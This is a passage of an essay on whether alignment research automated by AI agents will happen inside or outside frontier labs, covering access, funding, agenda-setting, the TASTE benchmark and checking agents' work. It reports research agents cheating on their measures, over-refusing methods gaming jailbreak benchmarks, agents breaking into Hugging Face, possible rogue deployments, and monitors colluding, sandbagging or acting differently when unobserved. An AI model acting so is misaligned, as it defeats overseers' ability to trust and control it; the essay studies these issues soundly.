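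In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used the company's benchmark results to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it had no controlled experiment to prove it. A near-doubling makes a lab's heavy spending on agents easier to understand. But these gains are in capability on clearly defined tasks and may not carry over to the fuzzier parts of alignment.

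### Early use of unreleased models

Lab staff can use a new model before outsiders can, and a lead of even a few months matters a lot when models improve quickly. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The comparison is rough, because Claude itself judged the sessions and the tasks varied from month to month.

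Delayed access to the newest model matters less on scorable problems, where an outsider with a weaker agent can partly compensate by making more attempts. Much research also studies older or open models, and loses little if the agent doing the work is a few months behind. Early access is essential for studying the newest model itself, especially to find faults before the company releases it or uses it internally.

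An outsider can do this too if the lab agrees. For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. This is important alignment research by people who did not work at any of the four companies, and it covers Google, which the usage figures from OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

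### Weights and training runs

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings or retrain it to change its behaviour. Open models provide their weights, so much of this research can happen anywhere, but the results may not hold for frontier models. For example, only Anthropic could have discovered that the weak-to-strong method failed on Sonnet 4.

Training runs are harder still to study from outside. To find out when a model began to deceive people, a researcher would want versions saved at many points in its training, and the data and rewards used at each stage. To test a fix, they would want to apply it and then continue the rest of the training, in case later stages undo it. After the July security failures, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout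 training, so some of its safety research has to happen during training.

A lab's records of its own agents at work are another valuable source of data. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, which is more than 20,000 in total. At that rate, an outside group with a million agent actions would expect only about 21 blocked ones, which is very little for studying how and why they happen.

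None of this is needed to test how a released model responds to a prompt, build a benchmark or work out what a good safety argument would look like. Premise 2 is therefore most convincing for research that has to change or closely examine a frontier model during training. It is much less convincing for general methods and conceptual work, which outsiders can often do with public models. If agents make the second kind of work cheap, a large part of automated alignment research could happen outside the labs while the final tests stay inside.

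### Knowledge of how the models were made

Some of what a lab knows never reaches the public, even when the lab brings in outside assessors. METR spent about 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

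Inside knowledge matters most for judging whether a particular model is safe. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen a private version of the report agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had far less information for making that judgement. General methods depend much less on inside knowledge, since researchers can develop them on open models and let the labs test whether they suit a particular training process.

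The labs have begun to publish more. In November, OpenAI released a record of how its models' pretraining loss had changed over time. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with his company's curve and noted that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The curves are more useful for tracking capabilities than for explaining why a model misbehaves.

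In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also announced plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. A researcher could then learn much of what an insider knows without joining the staff, but the announced role does not include directing Anthropic's research agents or changing how it trains its models.

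## Directing automated alignment research from outside the labs

The main objection to premise 2 is that outsiders can run their own research agents, even though they can't direct a lab's. A released model can do the research, with open-weight models as its subjects, as in most of the August study. Wen and colleagues published their code and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with the datasets and the older methods they compared against. The Shanghai researchers who built ReSI have already run such a system without working for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

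Open models are also getting closer to the frontier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks, and they did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Skill at hacking may not track skill at research, so the gap is only a rough guide to how far behind someone using only open models would be.

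### The case for building the tools early

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Hobbhahn, speaking for himself and not for Apollo, urged safety researchers to automate what they could at once instead of waiting for better models. He distinguished pipeline automation, in which agents carry out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which agents also come up with the ideas. He thought the models of the time could handle a fair amount of pipeline automation, but doubted that they could automate research.

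One of his examples is a monitor, an AI that watches another AI for misbehaviour. Before a new model comes out, researchers would prepare tests of whether it would collude with the AI it was watching or deliberately underperform on the tests. When the model arrived, they would run the tests and, if it passed, start using it as a monitor straight away. Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as top researchers to make nearly all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can help make the next one safer.

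He also proposed small organisations that would each try to automate one safety idea, and sketched a $2.5 million budget for one of them. Salaries would take $1 million, experiments $1.1 million, and a series of runs the last $400,000. Each run would cost twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If the method improved predictably with more compute, the funder would pay for larger runs. If not, the organisation would close or try again with a similar budget.

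The commenter who was raising money for an independent organisation thought the bottleneck was the software needed to get research out of existing models, and that setting it up could take over two years. A shared organisation could build it once and work with every safety group and independent researcher. The commenter did not expect the labs to do this. With good enough software, outsiders' agents might beat the labs' agents despite running on a weaker model.

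Later evidence gives that last hope little support. Anthropic's researchers found in April 2026 that prescribed workflows made their agents perform worse, so elaborate software may not compensate for a weaker model. One group can still build simpler tools for everyone, and in this case a lab built them and gave them away.

Safety research could still lose a lot of progress if it is slow to put agents to use. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an optimistic scenario from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which AI makes research three times faster for one year and ten times faster for another. Those two years would produce thirteen years' worth of progress, eleven more than without the speedup. Greenblatt thinks safety research might get only half of that benefit, or about six extra years, partly because of delays in integrating the agents. The same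 essay suggests postponing some labour-intensive projects until agents can do them. This fits with Hobbhahn's advice, because postponing that work would give researchers more time to build the tools.

### What 100 agents would cost

The April agents cost $22 an hour each, including the compute for their experiments. At that price, 100 agents working around the clock for 250 days would cost $13.2 million. They would work 600,000 hours in total, 750 times the agent hours in the whole April experiment.

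The price depends on the kind of experiment. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent in August, plus the cost of one GPU. If the GPU cost $3 an hour, 600,000 hours would cost about $4.2 million.

Neither figure includes the people needed to find problems and check results. An August run of five agents for 48 hours took 240 agent-hours, so 600,000 agent-hours would cover 2,500 such runs. If checking the outcome of each run took one person a working day, the checking would keep ten people busy full-time for a year. Someone would also have to find enough problems worth working on, and Chen and colleagues had ten problems.

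Most grants for outside researchers are much smaller than $13.2 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund can also offer cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) puts Amazon's cloud credits at £5 million. Applications are closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

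Other programmes open during 2026 included one from Schmidt Sciences, which offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, compute and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, and prioritises projects that put AI at the centre of the work.

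A few non-profits have far more money. Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). FAR.AI, another research non-profit, announced over $30 million from multiple funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The biggest grant went to Resolution, which launched in 2026 to automate alignment theory. Of its $160 million from Coefficient Giving, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and compute needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

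The table shows how much agent time each sum would buy at the April price if the recipient could spend all of it on agents. It converts pounds at $1.34.

| Funding | Amount | Agent-hours at $22 |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker credits, maximum | $50,000 | 2,300 |
| Alignment Project, average grant | about $600,000 | 27,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences award, maximum | $1 million | 45,000 |
| Alignment Project, largest grant | $1.34 million | 61,000 |
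| *100 agents for 250 days* | *$13.2 million* | *600,000* |
| FAR.AI | over $30 million | 1.4 million |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | 1.6 million |
| Resolution, guaranteed part | $108 million | 4.9 million |

A university researcher with an ordinary grant could repeat the April experiment many times but could not keep 100 agents running for a year. Resolution could pay for that year with about an eighth of its guaranteed funding. Groups that start with small grants sometimes receive large ones later. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus, one of the groups that formed Resolution, started with $143,000 in 2023.

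The labs still work on a larger scale. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day in October, so 22 such researchers would use $13.2 million of it in a working year at list prices. Outside funding is therefore good evidence that labs aren't the only ones who can afford this research, but it doesn't refute premise 2, which is about where most of the research will happen.

### How outside groups use agents

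One of Hobbhahn's commenters worried that automating experiments without the theory behind them could set off rapid self-improvement in AI before anyone had a framework that would work for superintelligence. Resolution is trying to automate both the experiments and the theory. Its founders come from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team, and they aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They want principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training will also behave well on long tasks in the real world. A handful of research directors will have wide freedom to set their area's direction and hire for it, so their job is the closest one outside the labs to the lab job in the career argument.

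*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes one of Resolution's first projects. A researcher wanted a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities, a theorem about smoothing sharp points and crossings in shapes defined by equations. The theorem underlies singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a neural network's errors to how well the network generalizes. The researcher and some agents first wrote a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan broken into small steps. An orchestrating agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which worked out the mathematics, wrote it in the proof language Lean and checked that the project was on track.

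The work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 in model use, and it produced around 600,000 lines of Lean. A budget of $13.2 million would pay for nearly a hundred projects like this one. Resolution has already used the result to extend its theory.

Theory suits outsiders partly because a proof checker such as Lean gives an agent reliable feedback without a lab's help. But Lean can't check whether a theorem was worth proving. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that its theorems will describe simplified settings, so even a formal proof will need supporting experiments. Its founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

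Other independent groups mostly study the labs' agents, as METR did at four companies. METR uses the access and free model use it gets from companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate.

### What money does not buy

Resolution expects some of the best models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods. A lab may refuse to share such a model with an outside group that has not invested heavily in security, or may be unable to share it if others also decide who gets access. Resolution is large partly so that many research projects can share one security team, which a professor with a £450,000 grant does not have.

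Late access weakens Hobbhahn's plan in particular. He wants researchers to plug each new model into a prepared pipeline and use it to make the next model safer. If outsiders get a model six months after the lab does, the lab may have nearly finished training its successor.

Production training runs are also out of reach. Even with $160 million, Resolution plans only small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs".

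Permission to act on a finding is the hardest thing to get from outside. Someone who discovers a dangerous flaw can tell the company, publish it or go to a government, but only the company can retrain the model or delay its release. METR wrote that there was no formal expectation that its early pilot tests on GPT-4 and Claude would inform deployment decisions. It also said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and asked people not to describe the pilots as audits. An employee may also fail to persuade the company, but can at least propose the fix to the people who run the training.

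### Arrangements in between, and who controls publication

Some outsiders get part of an employee's access without a permanent job. Wen and colleagues did some of the April research through the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the August study's first author was a fellow. That study included the trial on the unreleased Opus, and the study's code and benchmarks are public. So a fellow can contribute to research that needs a lab's private models and still publish it. However, Anthropic was glad to publicise these results, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle embarrassing ones.

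Evaluators have worked under widely varying terms. METR did its early pilots under a non-disclosure agreement that gave it no right to share its findings outside the labs. For its report on the four companies' internal agents, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic had more control over a review that METR published in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had based the review solely on the company's internal risk report.

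Newer terms give METR more access and more freedom. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

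Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the review that METR published in November. But METR had the right to tell readers whether the company had done so, and whether any findings depended heavily on what it removed.

Access also restricts what an evaluator can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only some METR staff can see the information. Researchers who use credits for released models face fewer restrictions because they don't receive company secrets.

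A government institute is another possibility. UK AISI says its staff have "priority access to top models", and it has recruited more than 100 technical people, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone who wants early access to several companies' models might do better there than at any one company.

### What independence is worth

Resolution's founders considered joining a lab, which would have solved their problems with security, access to models and knowledge of how training was going. They stayed out partly because "We might need to yell". If their research finds only obstacles to alignment, they expect it to be easier to be loud about them from outside. They also think that most safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, and that people hired to try something different tend to get drawn into urgent work on current models.

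Clark (2026), who works for Anthropic, similarly writes in *Import AI 461* that groups like Resolution can do this research while staying independent enough to raise the alarm if they think a lab is doing something dangerous. But an outsider has to know something about a particular model to raise the alarm about it, so this independence is most useful to groups that have negotiated both access and the right to publish.

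Independent groups can also compare companies. METR tested unreleased models at OpenAI and Google, which an Anthropic employee would have little chance of doing. A lab's account of its own safety is also more believable when an outsider has checked it. An employee could have reached METR's conclusion about Anthropic's early-warning threshold but might not have been free to publish it.

Publishing everything is also risky, because tools that automate alignment research may help people automate AI research in general. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had kept a proposal private for this reason. Resolution intends to publish quickly and openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused.

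AI labs fund some of the alignment research done outside them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR runs on donations but accepts free model use from companies it evaluates. OpenAI and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the project, about a fifth of its fund, and said that OpenAI would not influence which projects were chosen.

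The dependence could grow. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan points out that the money for scrutinising the labs would then depend on how highly investors value them. A fall in the labs' share prices could leave outside groups short of money, even if their research was good.

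### Which questions suit outsiders

OpenAI and Resolution have similar views on which research belongs inside the labs and which outside, although OpenAI is a lab and Resolution chose not to join one. OpenAI says the labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It wants outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans, partly in case today's main methods stop working as AI improves. Resolution agrees that people inside the labs are best placed to tackle some problems.

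Outsiders can work on several of the areas that Hobbhahn wanted to automate. They can build tests for any model they can use, and they can red-team it by having agents attack it to find its weaknesses. Monitoring is harder. An outside group could train a monitor against an AI that keeps trying to evade it, and Hobbhahn thinks that spending $1 million or more on this could bring steady improvement. But he says the biggest obstacle is a shortage of varied, realistic test environments, and the labs have the best records of how people and agents use their models.

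Outsiders are well placed to work on theory, look for the same flaw in several companies' models, and check whether a lab's published claims hold for the model it released. They struggle to answer questions that depend on a frontier model's training run or on what a company's own agents have been doing.

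## Choosing what AI agents should research

Wherever the agents run, someone has to decide what they work on. Premise 3 is that people's choices about this will still make a difference while agents do most of the research. Making these choices is usually called setting the agenda, which covers at least five decisions. Someone picks the problem, such as deception, and picks or builds a measure of success. Someone may also suggest a starting idea. A team of agents then needs a way to divide itself among approaches and a way to drop any that aren't working.

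A person could be valuable for one of these decisions and useless for another. In Anthropic's two large studies, people and agents shared them like this:

| Decision | April 2026 (weak teacher) | August 2026 (ten failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People | People |
| Measure of success | People | People |
| Starting idea | Agents, from a vague hint | Agents, or a researcher's idea in some runs |
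| Dividing agents among approaches | People, through the hints | Mostly agents |
| Dropping an approach | Agents | Agents |

### How the human role may change

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at UK AISI, outline two stages of automation in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. In the early stage, people set the targets and broad directions, while agents do fairly open-ended tasks such as raising a score on an alignment benchmark or building test environments. Both Anthropic studies fit this description.

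In the later stage, agents come up with new lines of research and new ways to measure progress on them. Bowkis and colleagues give the weak-teacher problem and PGR as an example of what agents might invent, but in April people supplied both. People would still set the high-level direction, divide up resources and evaluate what the agents produce, a role Bowkis and colleagues compare to that of a funding body.

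Funders can greatly influence research by cutting funding for one line of work and increasing it for another, but they mostly choose among the proposals that reach them. If people directing AI agents are in a similar position, they will first lose much of their say over which problems to study and which measures to use, and will keep control longest over how resources are divided and when to stop disappointing work.

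Agents also make more of these decisions in the early stage than the table shows. When someone tells agents to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, the agents still have to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to build and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Bowkis and colleagues point out that small decisions like these affect bigger ones, such as whether an experiment is valid.

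### Starting directions in April, starting ideas in August

The two Anthropic studies seem to give conflicting evidence on whether human direction helps. In April, Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents on the weak-teacher problem. They gave each agent in one team a different research direction and gave the other team none. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, notably self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

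The directions had to be vague, because the agents did much worse in smaller development runs when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool was skewed towards a few approaches. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted compute they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

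In August, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs, each from one idea they had collected from experienced researchers. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

They also tried giving the agents in a team different ideas, which is closer to the April design. On jailbreaks, seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea shared by all five agents, and seven had a different idea for each agent. The unguided teams finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

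To track variety, an AI model sorted every method into one of eight families, and the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the recent ones:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. H is 0 bits if they all come from one family and 3 bits if all eight families are equally common. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, about as varied as an even spread over 3.7 families, while teams with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. This lead in variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

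### How both results can be true

The most likely explanation is that Wen and colleagues' directions kept the team's ideas varied in April, while Chen and colleagues' seeds lost their effect almost immediately in August. The August instructions told agents to give the human idea a fair try but allowed them to abandon it if something else was clearly better. The agents could also see one another's scores, and they converged on whatever was scoring highest.

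The problems were different too. Researchers have published a lot on jailbreaks, so agents lose little by all settling on a good published approach. Across the ten August failures, variety stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. In April, the best known human-tuned method recovered only 0.23 of the gap, so a team that stuck to the obvious approaches was probably trying the wrong methods.

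The unguided agents in August also had human ideas to draw on, because every run began with a survey of the published literature. The comparison therefore measures what one more human idea adds to the many the agents already have. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help.

Chance may also have played a part. The April comparison used one team per condition and an older version of Claude, while the August comparison used many teams. I wouldn't conclude much from a single pair of teams, but the August result is firmer.

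 The August comparisons therefore deserve more weight.

If the August result holds up, a director adds little by supplying ideas. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, so giving them that idea at the start would have saved about an eighth of a 48-hour run. People aren't much better at ruling ideas out. Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

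Keeping a team's ideas varied may matter more, and a simple rule can help. In two extra August runs, agents could train a model only with methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. This raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The researchers' own ideas had scored 36 and 41, respectively. The novel methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse.

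### Knowing when to stop

Agents already drop some approaches by themselves. When working on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the August agents switched to a different type of training once it gave better results. Agents can also tell a bad idea from a good one that failed for a fixable reason. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with an evolutionary search, a program that keeps and varies ideas based only on their scores. If a method fails because its training became unstable, such a program may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the training logs, fix the settings and try again.

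The value of ending a whole project early depends on what else the compute could be used for, which an agent assigned to one problem has no reason to consider. In the week-long August trial on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end. Twelve agents with eight GPUs each then used about 7,700 GPU-hours, almost half the trial's compute, without improving on it. Nobody could have been sure in advance that they would find nothing better, but someone with other projects waiting for those GPUs might have stopped the trial earlier.

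### Choosing the problem and the measure

The experiments with starting directions and ideas did not test the choice of problem or measure, because the teams they compared worked on the same problem with the same measure. The April teams all tried to raise PGR on the same chat data. If raising it had been useless, the directed team would still have made faster progress than the others.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of measure matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues had teams work on one jailbreak benchmark at a time, methods that made the model refuse too much scored far higher than acceptable ones. On the HarmBench benchmark, the over-refusing methods closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed a check for excessive refusal closed 29%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

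But people are not especially good at foreseeing such problems. None of the April researchers predicted the ways their agents would cheat. On the coding data, for example, agents worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. The researchers had to keep maths and code out of the main search because agents found so many ways to solve them without the weak teacher. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to know before an experiment which benchmark will lead to methods that generalize. It may be more useful to notice quickly that a measure has failed and replace it.

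Testing how well a research director chooses problems would be harder. An experimenter could give two directors the same agents and budget, let each choose the problems, and see whose work made the next model safer. But their results would come in different units, so someone would have to judge which mattered more. Researchers have instead tested whether AI models can tell a promising research proposal from a weak one, which is easier to measure.

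### The TASTE benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agree with AI safety researchers about which of two proposals is better. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted them. One question was what to do when defences against prompt injection score well on benchmarks but keep failing against new attacks. After filtering, the final set had 45 questions, including some the team wrote itself. Claude wrote three new proposals for each question.

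Ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience judged the 135 proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher had scored both with strong confidence after the discussion, and the scores differed by at least two points. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

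The selection was necessary because, before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After discussion, strongly confident judgements matched those of researchers outside that discussion 68% of the time. For the final set, agreement was an estimated 77%, based on 85 of the pairs. That estimate often combines one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

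The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. The other 18 models all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on other tests.

### How much the TASTE scores show

Even the 60% score is uncertain, because with 92 pairs each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. If 19 models had all guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one reaching 60%. Fable 5 probably did better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it saw one proposal at a time.

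Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That leaves only about four correct answers among the other 18 pairs, where random guessing would average nine. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the team hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a bias that developers can correct.

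Some readers thought neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. The models did little reasoning and could not search the web. The 77% came from researchers who had discussed the proposals, while the 60% came from a model working alone. A lab choosing how to spend a month of agent time would give both researchers and models more time.

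### Other tests of research judgement

Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research judgement into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the outcomes, and tests the last two. Each model got eight fixed problems in AI research and development. It designed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them, so the model's own coding ability would not affect the result. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by a human expert. There were 24 experts in total, with at least two per task.

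Claude Opus 5.5 could reach the experts' score with less than half the compute, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. It did not have to choose a problem, and the tasks represent AI development in general, not alignment. But the result strengthens the August evidence that agents need little help with the choices that remain once someone has set the problem and the score.

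In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) call these two abilities tactical taste (how to climb the mountain) and strategic taste (which mountain to climb). They ranked 38 papers on training language models by how quickly each gathered citations, then asked models to predict the ranking from descriptions of the methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Those models are now old, and the team considers citation speed a flawed measure. A reader asked whether a human researcher could do well on the test, which nobody had checked.

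Other tests judge models' proposals against the research people did next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, both in the work they cited and in the ideas they proposed.

A smaller test of this kind used four alignment papers from 2026. Seven models were shown each paper's main finding without the follow-up experiments, and had up to 64 guesses at what those experiments were. Between them, the models guessed all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another, where the researchers had connected their finding to a training technique that none of the models suggested. The larger models were not clearly better than the smaller ones. However, many of the wrong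 guesses were sensible experiments, and the test gives no credit for proposing a better experiment than the ones in the paper.

### Is agreeing with experts the same as good judgement?

TASTE has a similar weakness, because the answers it counts as correct are opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A benchmark built from those physicists' preferences would have rewarded a model for backing research on the aether.

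In the recorded discussions between safety researchers, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to misread proposals and 9% to unfamiliarity with earlier work. A short conversation can fix both. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Discussion can bring researchers to agree on these judgments even when the judgments are wrong.

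Models can also learn to agree with researchers for bad reasons. When the team showed models examples of earlier preferences, the models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A lab that trained its agents to score well on a test like this might get agents that cater to the tastes of the people in charge.

The bigger problem for the career argument is that TASTE leaves out the contested pairs. It keeps those where a researcher was confident and saw a wide gap in quality, and many competent people could make the same choice on those. A director makes more difference on contested choices, where someone else would have chosen differently. The researchers agreed on those at a rate close to chance, and nobody knows whether any of the researchers were reliably right about them.

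Wen and colleagues suggest that judgement may matter less than variety, since a lab with cheap agents can try many directions and keep what works. That is a good answer for problems whose results can be scored. Trying many directions could even improve the TASTE test, because researchers could carry out proposals and compare the results with what people and models predicted. The human proposals behind TASTE each allowed four months and $15,000 of compute a month, so carrying out 50 of that size would cost at most $3 million in compute, and agents could do much of the work.

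If a lab tries everything on a fuzzy problem, it ends up with 50 sets of results and no score to rank them by. Someone still has to decide which results mattered, and a person who could do that reliably would be very valuable. So far, labs have no test to identify such a person among candidates.

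## Checking the alignment research that AI agents produce

Someone who can't predict which research will pay off may still be able to tell afterwards which results to believe. Premise 4 is that human checking will still make a difference while agents do most of the research. This is true only if agents make important mistakes and people catch some that scores and AI monitors miss.

Leike's 2022 plan assumed that judging alignment research is easier than inventing it. This was true for Wen and colleagues in April 2026, who spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent coming up with them. But results on their problem could be scored, and the methods used ideas that researchers could follow. They expect agents to eventually produce methods that are hard to verify if developers reward them only for results, and they suggest also training agents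 to make their work legible to people.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge its quality. The easiest kind to judge tries to raise or lower a number. One example in alignment is work to reduce how often a model tells users what they want to hear, since anyone can see whether the rate has fallen.

Ordinary science is harder to judge because someone has to interpret the results. Betley and colleagues (2025), for example, trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. No single score can confirm their explanation, but other researchers can change the training data and see whether that explanation or a rival one predicts the result.

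A checker can only assess conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it. In alignment, one example is working out how an AI could cause a catastrophe and whether a lab's safety plan covers every possibility. Events may eventually show whether it does, but the lab has to judge the plan before then.

These categories depend on how people can check the work, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. The answer to a question can also become easier to check over time. People argued for years about whether an AI might pretend to share its trainers' aims, until models became capable enough for researchers to test this.

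Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking the first two kinds, since scientists have a good record of reaching agreement on them. He is much more worried about conceptual work, because disagreements in philosophy, politics and long-range forecasting tend to persist.

### Judging the work or its author

A checker can look at a piece of research or at the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a physicist can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while most other people have to rely on the authors' reputations and the publisher's reviewers. In alignment, a checker might judge the output by rerunning an agent's experiment, or judge the process by giving the same agent similar problems with known answers to see how often it gets them right.

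Most checking relies on both reviewing the work and having reason to trust whoever did it. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch every honest mistake and still miss a bug that the employee planted on purpose, so the review works only if the manager also has reason to trust the employee. People usually have some evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but Carlsmith thinks similar evidence about an AI may be harder to get.

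Evidence about the process matters more as the research gets harder to judge directly. Suppose people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. They can train an AI on the first level, test it on the second, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on the third. The estimate fails if the AI deliberately behaves differently when it thinks nobody can check.

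### How honest agents could still mislead a lab

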